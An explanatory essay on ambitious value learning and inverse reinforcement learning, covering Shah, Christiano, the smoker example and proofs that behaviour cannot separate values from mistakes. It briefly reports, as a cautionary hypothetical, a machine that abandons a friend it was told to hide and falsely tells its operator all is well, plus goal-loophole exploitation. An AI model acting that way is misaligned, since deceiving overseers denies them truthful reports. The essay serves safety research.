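# Ambitious value learning: inferring what people value from what they do and say

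## What ambitious value learning aims at and what it assumes

Ambitious value learning is a proposal from AI safety research for how an AI system should get its goals. Designers would have the system infer what people value from how they behave and act on the result, instead of writing the goals themselves. If the inference succeeded, the system could serve people's values better than people do themselves, and could keep serving them in situations nobody has yet faced.

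Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines it as building a system that learns a utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In Shah's definition, the function must be explicit, meaning that it exists as a distinct part of the system. It can depend on the whole history of events, so it can score how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. It must also capture what people care about well enough that even a system far more capable than they are could safely maximise it. Shah says in the post that he will go on to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong target.

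### An answer to the specification problem

Shah offers ambitious value learning as a solution to what he calls the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system. Producing that behaviour is a separate problem, so a definition may solve the specification problem even if no one could carry it out in practice. In roughly the same way, the rules of chess and an exhaustive search of every possible game define perfect play, although no computer could ever finish the search.

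The case for learning a definition of what people value starts from how badly hand-written definitions do. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent machine with the task of ridding a human body of cancerous cells without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. When a system maximises a function that leaves out something people care about, it will often push the missing quantity to an extreme, because doing so doesn't lower the function's value and may raise it slightly. Soares also cites a small real case, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection) to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an oscillator on an abstract model of the circuit board, but on the physical board it turned the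 printed tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines, a possibility the engineers had not considered.

Soares argues that patching such goals one loophole at a time does not help much, because the system is still searching for the highest score and will use the nearest remaining loophole. He bases his alternative on an analogy with image recognition. Nobody can write a formal rule that picks out cats in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it. Shah similarly reasons that machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space of possibilities, so with suitable data it might find the right utility function.

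The phrase "suitable data" covers a great deal. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and as much data as the learner could want, including the results of placing a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watching what they do. When a reader asked whether he really meant this, as opposed to asking people questions or observing them in ordinary life, Shah confirmed it and added a sentence to the post. These assumptions remove several problems that any actual system would meet:

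- The system might act on its utility function before learning has converged, while the function is still badly wrong.
- Circumstances might change so much that a function learned under the old ones no longer holds (researchers call this distributional shift).
- The learning process might settle on a function that beats all its near neighbours but is far from the best available, and the search for good actions might get stuck in the same way.

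Shah does not treat ambitious value learning as a complete solution to AI safety, because all three problems would remain even with a perfect definition of what to maximise.

Shah also assumes that the AI system maximises expected utility, and says he does so by fiat. He notes the usual grounds for this assumption, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and AIXI. Under the theorem, an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. AIXI is a theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Neither shows that people have a utility function, and people's choices often contradict one another. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley objects to utility functions more broadly, arguing that they run into difficulty wherever several independent objectives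 matter at once and none reduces to another.

Shah responds to the worry about contradictory choices by saying that one could in theory rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. This shows that there is a function to aim at but doesn't help find it, because making the ranking already requires all the hard judgements. A reader of the post complained that "best" was as unclear as "true" had been, and Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively.

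Another reader objected to the simulated environments. People with different experiences become different people with different values, the reader argued, so false memories would change the values being studied. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and adding experiences without deleting any. But he conceded that if values do vary with life history in this way, that is a problem for this framework and for every other one in which an AI system maximises some expected utility, and he did not plan to resolve it.

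### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The word "ambitious" comes from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote on Arbital in October 2015. He observed that people who want a machine that "learns what I want" can mean very different things. An ambitious system learns the user's preferences over very long-term outcomes, so that if the user died tomorrow it could keep pursuing their goals. A narrow system learns that the user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. It may correct mistakes that the user would recognise as mistakes, but it does not set aside the user's short-term aims in favour of something it has worked out would be better for them.

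Christiano thought the narrow project was relatively tractable and the ambitious one very hard. The ambitious learner must infer people's preferences on questions where they are unsure and inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and extend them to remote questions such as which kinds of creature deserve concern. He still saw a reason to want the ambitious version, because a sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and it is not clear that a less ambitious approach would let people use that ability.

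He nevertheless ends the essay by defending the narrow approach, which he thinks may achieve more than it first appears to. People have fairly clear intermediate goals, such as keeping control of the AI systems they deploy and coming to understand what they want. A machine could use all its abilities to pursue these goals and leave the ultimate questions to its users. It might also learn enough about a person to remove errors from their deliberation. One could then define a good outcome as one the person would judge good after thinking for a long time with help. A commenter on Shah's post later proposed a similar system, which would first learn how people want to work out their values and then learn the values. These are plausibility arguments, and they depend on the machine acquiring a robust grasp of concepts like "meaningful control". Christiano wrote that the relation between narrow value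 learning and the control of superintelligent systems was not yet well understood.

Imitation learning is more modest still. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes it as the study of algorithms that improve by mimicking a teacher's decisions and behaviour. A system that only imitates can at best match its teacher. Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, counts imitation as the simplest kind of narrow value learning and points out that other kinds do not have this limit. A supervisor can often judge a performance she could not give herself, so a system that learns from her preferences between behaviours may come to outperform her.

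Superhuman performance, then, does not by itself separate the ambitious project from the narrow one. Breadth does. Shah suggests ranking narrow learners by the range of situations in which they give sensible results: one that works out which food I like is very specific, one that identifies my life goals and helps me achieve them is very general, and one that behaves well on all possible inputs would be close to ambitious value learning under another name. (Shah defines the narrow kind by the behaviour it produces and Christiano by the goals the system learns, though Shah thinks that both are pointing at the same thing.)

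### Behaviour, policy and reward

The proposal draws on technical work in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) explain IRL with the example of a car trying to merge from a slip road into busy motorway traffic. To merge safely, the car needs some idea of what the driver already in the lane is trying to do.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions and speeds of the two cars. The *actions* are the things the driver in the lane can do, such as braking, easing off or accelerating. A *policy* is a full account of what the driver does in every state. A *reward function* gives each step of the drive a number for how good it is. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum of features:

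R = w₁ × (safety of the gap) + w₂ × (progress along the road)

The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the driver cares about each feature. One further quantity, the discount factor γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy from a given starting state is the total reward one can expect from following it:

V = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the total.

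Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that best explains behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and searches for a policy with the highest value. If drivers in the lane regularly give up speed to open a gap, the learner infers that w₁ is large compared with w₂.

The learner infers rewards instead of copying the policy because a reward function transfers better to new conditions, a reason Stuart Russell gave when he introduced the problem and Arora and Doshi repeat. Suppose ice changes how the cars respond to their brakes. A policy learned on dry tarmac may now cause a crash, and there is no simple way to revise it. But the driver still prefers a safe gap, and the learner can use that preference to compute a new policy for the ice. Ambitious value learning relies on the same property on a vastly larger scale, because the human values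 it infers would have to guide decisions across the whole future.

Classical IRL, however, assumes that the observed agent acts optimally, which makes it unsuitable for ambitious value learning. Shah explained why in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). If the learner assumes that people already do what is best by their own values, then the behaviour that maximises the inferred reward is the behaviour people already show, so the system can match human performance but not exceed it. His example is a graduate student who plans badly, works frantically near the deadline for a paper, and misses it. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has to conclude something like "graduate students like to miss deadlines", whereas one that allowed for bad planning could conclude that the student wanted to finish on time,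 and could help.

### Noisy rationality

To do better than people, then, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how what people want turns into what they do, errors included. A common choice is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions gives the probabilities. When decisions follow one another, as they do on a road, the value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. β measures how reliably the person chooses higher-value actions.

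Suppose the driver in the lane can ease off, with a value of 1, or hold speed, with a value of 0. The probability of easing off is e^β / (e^β + 1). At β = 0 this is 50%, so the choice is random. At β = 1 it is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. At β = 3 it is 20.1 / 21.1, or 95%, and as β grows further the driver comes closer to always choosing the better option. The probability also depends on the gap between the values. If holding speed were worth 0.9 instead of 0, a driver with β = 3 would ease off only 57% of the time, which matches the observation that people make more mistakes when their options are close in value.

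A learner can use the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the driver prefers easing off (values 1 and 0) or prefers holding speed (values 0 and 1). After it sees the driver ease off once, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are 2.7 to 1 if β = 1 and 20 to 1 if β = 3. If a driver with β = 1 eases off four times and holds speed once, the odds are again about 20 to 1. A learner that assumed perfect choice could explain this mixed record only by supposing that the driver did not care either way.

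The formula lets a learner treat some actions as mistakes, which is the minimum ambitious value learning needs. But it only allows for random slips that become rarer as they become more serious. A learner using it will infer that whatever a person does most often in a given situation is best by that person's own standards. If a student could start a paper early or late and nearly always starts late, the learner will conclude that the student prefers to start late.

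### Where the idea came from

Russell posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page abstract for a conference on learning theory. According to Arora and Doshi, he had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. Andrew Ng and Russell supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is always large. It even includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, which makes all policies equally good. To select from the set, they chose a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not guarantee that the chosen function is the one the agent actually has.

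Most of the work that followed had narrow aims. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used IRL to perform nearly as well as an expert by the expert's own standards, even when the algorithm did not recover the expert's true reward function. In a well-known application, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. This kind of success requires a reward function that produces good flying, even if it doesn't correctly describe what the pilot values.

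The ambitious aim came separately, from the study of hypothetical superintelligent machines. In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) argued that agents built to maximise a reward signal would often pursue goals that conflict with people's, since collecting reward is not a human goal. He proposed "value learners" instead. A value learner considers many possible utility functions, assigns each a probability based on what it has observed, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. Suppose it gives one function a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. A bold plan scores 1 on the first and −5 on the second, for an average of −0.8. A cautious plan scores 0.5 and 0.4, for an average of 0.47, so the agent takes the cautious plan even though the more probable function favours the bold one. Dewey's scheme can learn any utility function, provided that someone tells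 the agent what counts as evidence about it. For human values, a large part of specifying that evidence is choosing a behavioural model.

Soares wrote his report on the value learning problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. In it he stressed that a machine could understand its makers' intentions without acting on them. Similarly, people know that sex evolved for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without regret. Designers would therefore have to make the system act on what it learned about human values. Soares thought IRL was a possible start, but that existing versions missed part of the problem because people care about more than what they observe. For example, an operator might ask the machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine could instead abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well,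 and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. If she believed the report, the operator might prefer what she saw to what she would have seen had the machine obeyed, but she would be horrified to learn the truth.

*Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), a February 2019 notice for a Cambridge reading group on Shah's posts, already described the approach as the "traditional" research agenda in AI safety.

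Researchers have since examined two difficulties with ambitious value learning. The first is that behaviour reflects both what people want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Separating the two remains hard even with unlimited data and computing power, a case Christiano called the "easy goal inference problem". The second is that an ambitious learner has to evaluate situations unlike any that people have met, and, as Shah wrote in 2019, people have not yet developed criteria for judging them.

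## Why predicting people perfectly does not reveal what they want

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of one person's behaviour, listing what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The easy goal inference problem is to work out from this table a reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

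Christiano calls this version easy because, like Shah's assumptions of unlimited data and computing power, it leaves out almost all the practical engineering difficulties. The learner's answer can take any sensible form, not just a utility function, and it can be somewhat wrong. Christiano still thought the problem was wide open, and very hard even for an imaginary person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

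He still thought that observing users, inferring their preferences and helping them was a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers could start building such systems immediately. But he expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour and good imitations of experts anyway, and he wanted to know what else safety would require.

### Accuracy leads only to a copy

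A learner with the table can build a perfectly accurate model of the person. But a system that acts on that model only imitates the person, so it repeats whatever the person does badly.

To do better, the system has to depart from the table at some entries, and it needs a basis for choosing which ones. The behavioural model provides this by marking some of the person's actions as mistakes. Christiano calls this an error model and says that it "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". It determines what the system will do differently from the person.

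*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. It warns that a model could predict this person well and still fail to identify what he values. Such people are common. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) estimated from a national survey that 67.7% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and that 53.3% had tried in the past year. Only 8.8% had recently succeeded.

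There are at least two ways to read this smoker. He may want cigarettes and say he wants to quit because it is the polite thing to say (call this the taste reading). Or he may want to quit and be addicted (the addiction reading). Some made-up numbers show why the table cannot choose between them. Let the pull of a cigarette be its value to him plus any craving he would rather be without, and let him light up with the probability that noisy rationality gives for that pull, with β = 3:

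| Reading | Value of a cigarette to him | Unwanted craving | Total pull | Chance he lights up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | +1 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| Addiction | −1 | +2 | 1 | 95% |

Watching a smoker for longer gives the learner a better estimate of his total pull toward smoking, but no information about how to divide it between value and craving. If he smokes more after dinner, either cigarettes are worth more to him then or the craving is stronger. A learner can infer what a driver prefers because rival hypotheses give the driver's actions different probabilities. For the smoker, both explanations agree on how likely he is to smoke each cigarette, so watching him doesn't change the learner's initial odds between them.

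The two readings call for opposite kinds of help. On the taste reading, a helpful system would find him cheap cigarettes and not lecture him about smoking. On the addiction reading, it would get him medication and counselling, and perhaps plan a route home that avoids the tobacconist. A system that wrongly adopted the taste reading would harm him with every packet it supplied, even though his behaviour would still match its predictions.

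One might object that the readings do make different predictions. If he talks about quitting only out of politeness, he should not be buying nicotine patches in secret. This is a fair point against the crude version of the taste reading, and it is hard to put all those attempts to quit down to good manners. But someone who favours the taste reading can repair it. Perhaps the smoker enjoys thinking of himself as a man who is trying. Perhaps he wants to quit on Monday and wants to smoke on Tuesday, and is not mistaken on either day. Each repair restores the fit with the table. Most people will find the repaired story far-fetched, I suspect, but they will be relying on what they already believe about smokers. (Researchers have since proved a general result of this kind.)

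### A real dispute over addiction

Caplan (2006) defends something like the taste reading in *The Economics of Szasz*, arguing that substance abuse is simply an unusually strong preference for alcohol or drugs over other goods. He says few alcoholics admit to these priorities because expressing regret is an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions. VanFrank and colleagues treat tobacco dependence as a chronic condition driven by nicotine addiction, but they too caution that some answers to the survey may reflect what respondents thought was socially desirable.

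Caplan proposes a "gun-to-the-head test" for unclear cases. If a strong enough incentive changes what a person does, the person was able to act differently all along and preferred not to. Threatening a paralysed man with a gun would not make him walk, but the same threat would make most drinkers stop drinking. Caplan adds that many heavy users of drugs and alcohol will stop for a moderate payment.

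The test shows that the smoker is able to refrain, but it does not show which of the two readings is right. The threat of losing 100 outweighs a pull of 1, whether that pull comes from a value of 1 or from a craving of 2 set against a value of −1. Caplan also allows that models of inner conflict might fit a moderate user who says he wants to quit, but his argument is mainly about the heavy user who only wants to be left alone. He concludes that more and better empirical research cannot settle whether something is a mental illness, and that only ethical reasoning could, if anything can. Christiano takes a similar position on mistakes in general. He sees no way to use predictive accuracy to separate the good part of a person's decisions from the bad part.

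### Writing the mistakes down

If data cannot supply the behavioural model, psychologists might write one, but Christiano doubted that this would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. In his view, human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added. The most likely principled answer to "what is the human brain optimizing?" is therefore something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone wants. He thought cognitive science might eventually solve the problem but was much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

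Evans and colleagues tried modeling one well-studied bias, hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. The simplest version divides a reward d days away by 1 + d. A person then prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts as only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these count as $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches and takes the $100.

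The researchers simulated people walking around a small grid to find somewhere to eat. In one set of three trips, the walker ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that doesn't model temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The researchers' own learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, drew the opposite conclusion from the same trips, but it gave only a 0.59 probability that the walker prefers the café. That probability rises if the researchers assume in advance that people seldom act at random.

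Knowing which bias a person has is also not enough to infer what they want. One of the simulated walkers, Alice, takes the shortest route to the café, doesn't foresee that she will weaken near the doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth has similar preferences and discounts the future in the same way, but she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes more generally that there are several ways to formalise an agent's hyperbolic discounting, so whoever builds the learner must still choose among them.

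### Staying in narrow domains

Christiano accepts that inverse reinforcement learning has worked so far with simple models of human error. In a sufficiently narrow domain, people behave approximately rationally, and a simple account of their errors is approximately right. He thinks the method can work for driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the effects of those decisions are not confined to a narrow domain.

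Residents might oppose every new building in their city and also complain about the rent. They may care more about quiet streets than about cheap housing, or they may not realize that blocking new buildings can raise rents. A planning system would have to determine which explanation is right before it could improve on their decisions, and treating their behavior as random error describes neither case well.

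Inferring what people want can be hard even in a small domain. Smoking, for example, involves one product and one repeated decision. Driving is tractable because drivers mostly do what they are trying to do and everyone agrees on what counts as a slip. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), a blogger's reply to Caplan, makes a related point about the economist's distinction between what people cannot do and what they do not want to do. Nobody challenges a model on a typical case where everything makes sense. If people have argued about a case for years, a model's good record elsewhere is weak evidence that it is right about that case.

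Christiano says inverse reinforcement learning in simple domains might become part of something larger, but he thinks this would take new ideas.

### Asking people, or letting them reflect

Asking the smoker what he wants would add nothing to the table, which already contains his answers to every question anyone might ask him, including "I want to quit." The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give those words against his smoking. If a learner puts what people say ahead of what they do, it assumes a model of behaviour in which people can be mistaken in what they do but never in what they say.

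In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter whom others address as Wei makes a more careful proposal with two stages. In the first, the system learns only how people want their lives to go while they are still working out their values. They might want a safe and supportive place to think, talk with others and work on the philosophical questions, with help and safeguards from the AI but no other strong pressure. In the second, the system works out which future lives would fit that description and learns the full utility function from those lives alone.

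Shah answered that this is ambitious value learning with a particular structure built in. The system uses only a small part of what people do: what they say about how they want to reflect, and how they behave in the lives they would choose. It therefore assumes a behavioural model in which people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this model was better than most and that it could work, but it could also be false. For example, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about.

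Wei accepted the example and added that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He wrote that he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he did not know how to safely let an AI argue with him about his values. Shah agreed that the proposal would miss the true utility function in that case, but thought it might come close enough for a great future.

The smoker example shows how much depends on that last hope. Suppose he asks to spend two months away from cigarettes before deciding, and at the end says he is glad to be free of them. The two months cleared his head if the addiction reading is right, but on the taste reading he asked for them because it was the respectable thing to ask for, and they took away a pleasure he used to value. I find the first account much more believable, and a designer might reasonably build it in, but it would then be the designer's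 assumption and not something inferred from what the smoker said and did.

### Protecting people's agency

A commenter under Christiano's post suggested that where a preference is undefined or very uncertain, the system could maximise the person's agency instead of trying to satisfy that preference, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well. For example, if the system can't tell which career someone would prefer, it can keep several open. This approach is less ambitious but safer, and in many cases it looks worthwhile.

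Respecting a person's agency helps less when the system is unsure which actions are mistakes. If a smoker smokes because he likes it, the system respects his agency by leaving his cigarettes on the table. If he smokes because he is addicted, the craving limits his agency, so the system might protect it by taking the cigarettes away, as he asked it to yesterday. The system needs at least part of a behavioural model to know what counts as agency.

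A comment under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah's later survey of the programme, raises a similar difficulty about manipulation. If other people have AI systems, a user's own system must do more than avoid interfering with the user's moral thinking. It must also protect the user from manipulation by those other systems, and it must tell manipulation apart from honest discussion, or the user could not safely talk to anyone. The commenter thought a system that could do this would be only a small step from one that could actively help with the thinking, but still considered protection worth studying separately in case it turned out to be much easier.

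### Where this leaves the programme

Shah published *Future directions for ambitious value learning* in November 2018. He holds to the aim of exceeding human performance, because if safe methods cannot do it, economic incentives will probably push people towards unsafe methods that can. That requires an account of human mistakes. A learner cannot infer the mistakes and the values together without further assumptions, and any specific behavioural model that designers write down will be wrong, because people are too complicated. What remains is the hope of finding a utility function that is good enough, even if it is not the true one. Shah declined to say how feasible the remaining approaches were, since researchers were still developing them:

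- Designers can assume a behavioural model, as Evans and colleagues did, and accept that it will be somewhat wrong. They can also have the system learn the model along with the values, using weaker assumptions than noisy rationality.
- Researchers can look inside the planner, which for people means the brain, to distinguish processes that produce the same behaviour. A reader of Shah's earlier post had objected that one would still need to know how to interpret what one found there.
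- Designers can build in assumptions about how behaviour relates to values, such as that regret is bad, or that what people say and what they do should mostly agree. Shah was optimistic about this, but knew of no work that tried to resolve conflicts between speech and action, which is the smoker's whole difficulty.
- The system can optimise less hard. A quantilizer, for example, ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent, which limits the damage when the utility function is slightly wrong.

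Everyday experience gives the third approach some support. Shah remarked in the comments that people infer one another's goals surprisingly well. He was not sure why, but guessed that people might be born with suitable assumptions.

Shah does not count uncertainty about the utility function as a solution, and says most researchers don't either, although it is useful for other purposes, such as getting a system to ask before it acts. Once a system has learned everything it can, it averages over the remaining possibilities and maximises the result, which is again a single utility function. Suppose it initially gives the addiction reading a 60% probability and the taste reading 40%. No observation can change those probabilities, so it ends up valuing a cigarette at 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2 and tries to stop the man from smoking. If the initial probabilities were reversed, it would value a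 cigarette at 0.2 and buy him cigarettes.

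## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Noisy rationality cannot separate values from mistakes even in a single choice. The chance that the driver in the lane eases off depends only on β times the difference in value between easing off and holding speed. If he eases off 73% of the time, that product is 1. More observations would make the estimate of the product more precise without determining either β or the difference in value. A difference of 1 with β = 1, a difference of 0.1 with β = 10, and a difference of −1 with β = −1 all give 73%.

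The first two combinations describe the same preference, held strongly by a careless driver or weakly by a careful one. The ambiguity is harmless for this choice alone, because multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best. But it matters if people are more careful about some things than others. Suppose the driver also picks one radio station over another 73% of the time. If β is 1 for both choices, he cares about them equally. If β is 1 in traffic and 10 for music, he cares ten times as much about easing off, and a system would need that ratio to trade one against the other.

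In the third combination, the driver prefers to hold speed and tends to choose whatever he likes less. This is hard to believe, but it fits the data exactly as well as the others. Learners rule it out by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people mostly choose what they prefer, but no amount of driving data can support that assumption over its opposite.

Economists use the same formula but interpret the noise differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually assume the person sees things that the analyst does not. On this account the driver always chooses the best option, and on the 27% of occasions when he held speed he had a reason, such as a lorry close behind him. Both accounts predict the same frequencies, but a system that eased off every time would do worse than the driver on this account and better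 than him under noisy rationality.

Some ambiguity remains even if the learner knows exactly how the person's planner works, meaning the process that turns what they want into what they do. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of a noisily rational person's choice probabilities is always a reward function that fits their behaviour. For the driver, this gives rewards of −0.31 for easing off and −1.31 for holding speed. These differ by 1, as they should, but they only restate what he does. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), one expert's behaviour fixes the reward function only up to an arbitrary quantity attached to each state, and analysts need a further convention to settle that quantity. An ambitious learner faces even more ambiguity because it doesn't know the planner.

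### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's good sense, biases and lapses. If π is the policy the person actually follows, the pair is *compatible* with the person when

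p(R) = π

Noisy rationality is one planner, and hyperbolic discounting is another. The proofs use planners that return a definite action in each state, but a state can include the person's whole history, so the proofs also cover habits and apparently random behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows π perfectly, as Christiano does with his complete table, and that it also knows the environment. The learner must then split π into a planner and a reward function.

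They prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy π and reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a case of Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. It also has a simple form in probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains a person's behaviour, a learner has to average over planners:

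P(π | R) = sum over all p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is the probability the learner assigns to each planner p before observing the person. The learner needs it to calculate the left-hand side and cannot get it by observing the person.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help either, because π already specifies what they do in every situation. More situations often do help when the agent is optimal. For example, a driver who slows down might be courteous or might fear a crash, and watching them on a road where courtesy is dangerous would show which.

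### How bad a wrong guess can be

The regret of a machine's policy m under a reward function R is the value of the best policy minus the value of m:

Reg(m, R) = V(best, R) − V(m, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues' 2017 work on machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum across all policies and reward functions.

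One can see why by comparing a reward function R with its negative. The best policy for −R is the worst policy for R. The machine's regret under −R is therefore V(m, R) − V(worst, R), and adding the two regrets cancels V(m, R):

Reg(m, R) + Reg(m, −R) = V(best, R) − V(worst, R)

The two regrets add up to the same total for every policy m, so at least one of them is at least half that total. In a single choice between an option worth 1 under R and an option worth −1, the total is 2. A machine that picks the first option has a regret of 0 if R is right and 2 if −R is right. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

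This is a claim about the worst case. The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", but the bound guarantees only half the maximum. It also doesn't give the probability that the person has one of the reward functions that lead to this regret. To estimate that probability, the learner needs a reason to prefer one compatible pair to another.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

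Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever they fit a curve to data. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, and people choose the line because it is simple. A learner could likewise choose the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Armstrong wrote in an earlier post, which Shah later republished in his series on value learning, that he had at first thought this might work.

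He and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. They then construct pairs that are compatible with any person, nearly as short as any pair can be, and useless or dangerous as accounts of what the person wants:

- An *indifferent* planner returns π whatever the reward function is. Its partner is a reward function that gives 0 to everything.
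- A *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else.
- An *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
- A *reversed* pair (−p, −R) comes from any compatible pair (p, R), including the one that sensible people would accept. The planner −p flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Since it receives −R, the two signs cancel and it returns p(R), which is π.

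A commenter under Armstrong's post supplied a good test case. He had gone to the kitchen that morning and picked up a knife. He could then have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made a sandwich. With made-up numbers for the sensible pair, the possible explanations look like this:

| Pair | Reward for the sandwich | Reward for stabbing | Predicted action | What a machine maximising the reward would favour |
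|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | +1 | −1 | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Sandwich | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Sandwich | Sandwich, because he made one |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Sandwich | Stabbing |
| Reversed | −1 | +1 | Sandwich | Stabbing |

The greedy pair's reward function gives the highest reward to whatever the person does. A machine that maximised it would therefore copy his mistakes too, even though the pair looks harmless in this example.

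Each of these pairs can be described by adding a little code to the shortest program for any compatible pair. A short routine that applies p to R turns that program into one for π. Another short routine turns π into, for example, the greedy pair's reward function, which returns 1 if the action is the one π takes and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner needs only a loop that finds the largest of several numbers. None of these routines gets longer when the person is more complicated, so each of the first three pairs is at most a constant longer than the simplest compatible pair. The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the original. If the shortest pair took ten million bits and the routines took 300, the difference would be 0.003%.

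A constant can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about a thousand to one. But an advantage this small depends on the programming language, so it can't reliably favour the sensible pair over its reverse. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost, and in a language built around costs, the planner that minimises could be the shorter one. A learner using that language might correctly describe the person as minimising a cost −R, then cause a disaster by maximising −R.

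Armstrong and Mindermann state their results for a "reasonable" language, one in which the routines above are short. They acknowledge that the results fail in some other languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair needs a program several pages long. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open question.

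They also try other measures of simplicity. One might penalise slow programs, since the greedy planner has to check every available action and so runs π many times. This doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs π once, or the greedy pair, provided that planners can read a reward function's code. The greedy planner can then recognise the special form "1 if π does this", run π once and return the answer. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy pair. If the two parts must be about equally complex, one can divide the states into two groups and use a different pair in each. Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, found the proof suggestive but cautioned that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to the methods machine learning engineers use to favour simple models.

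### The part that remains a conjecture

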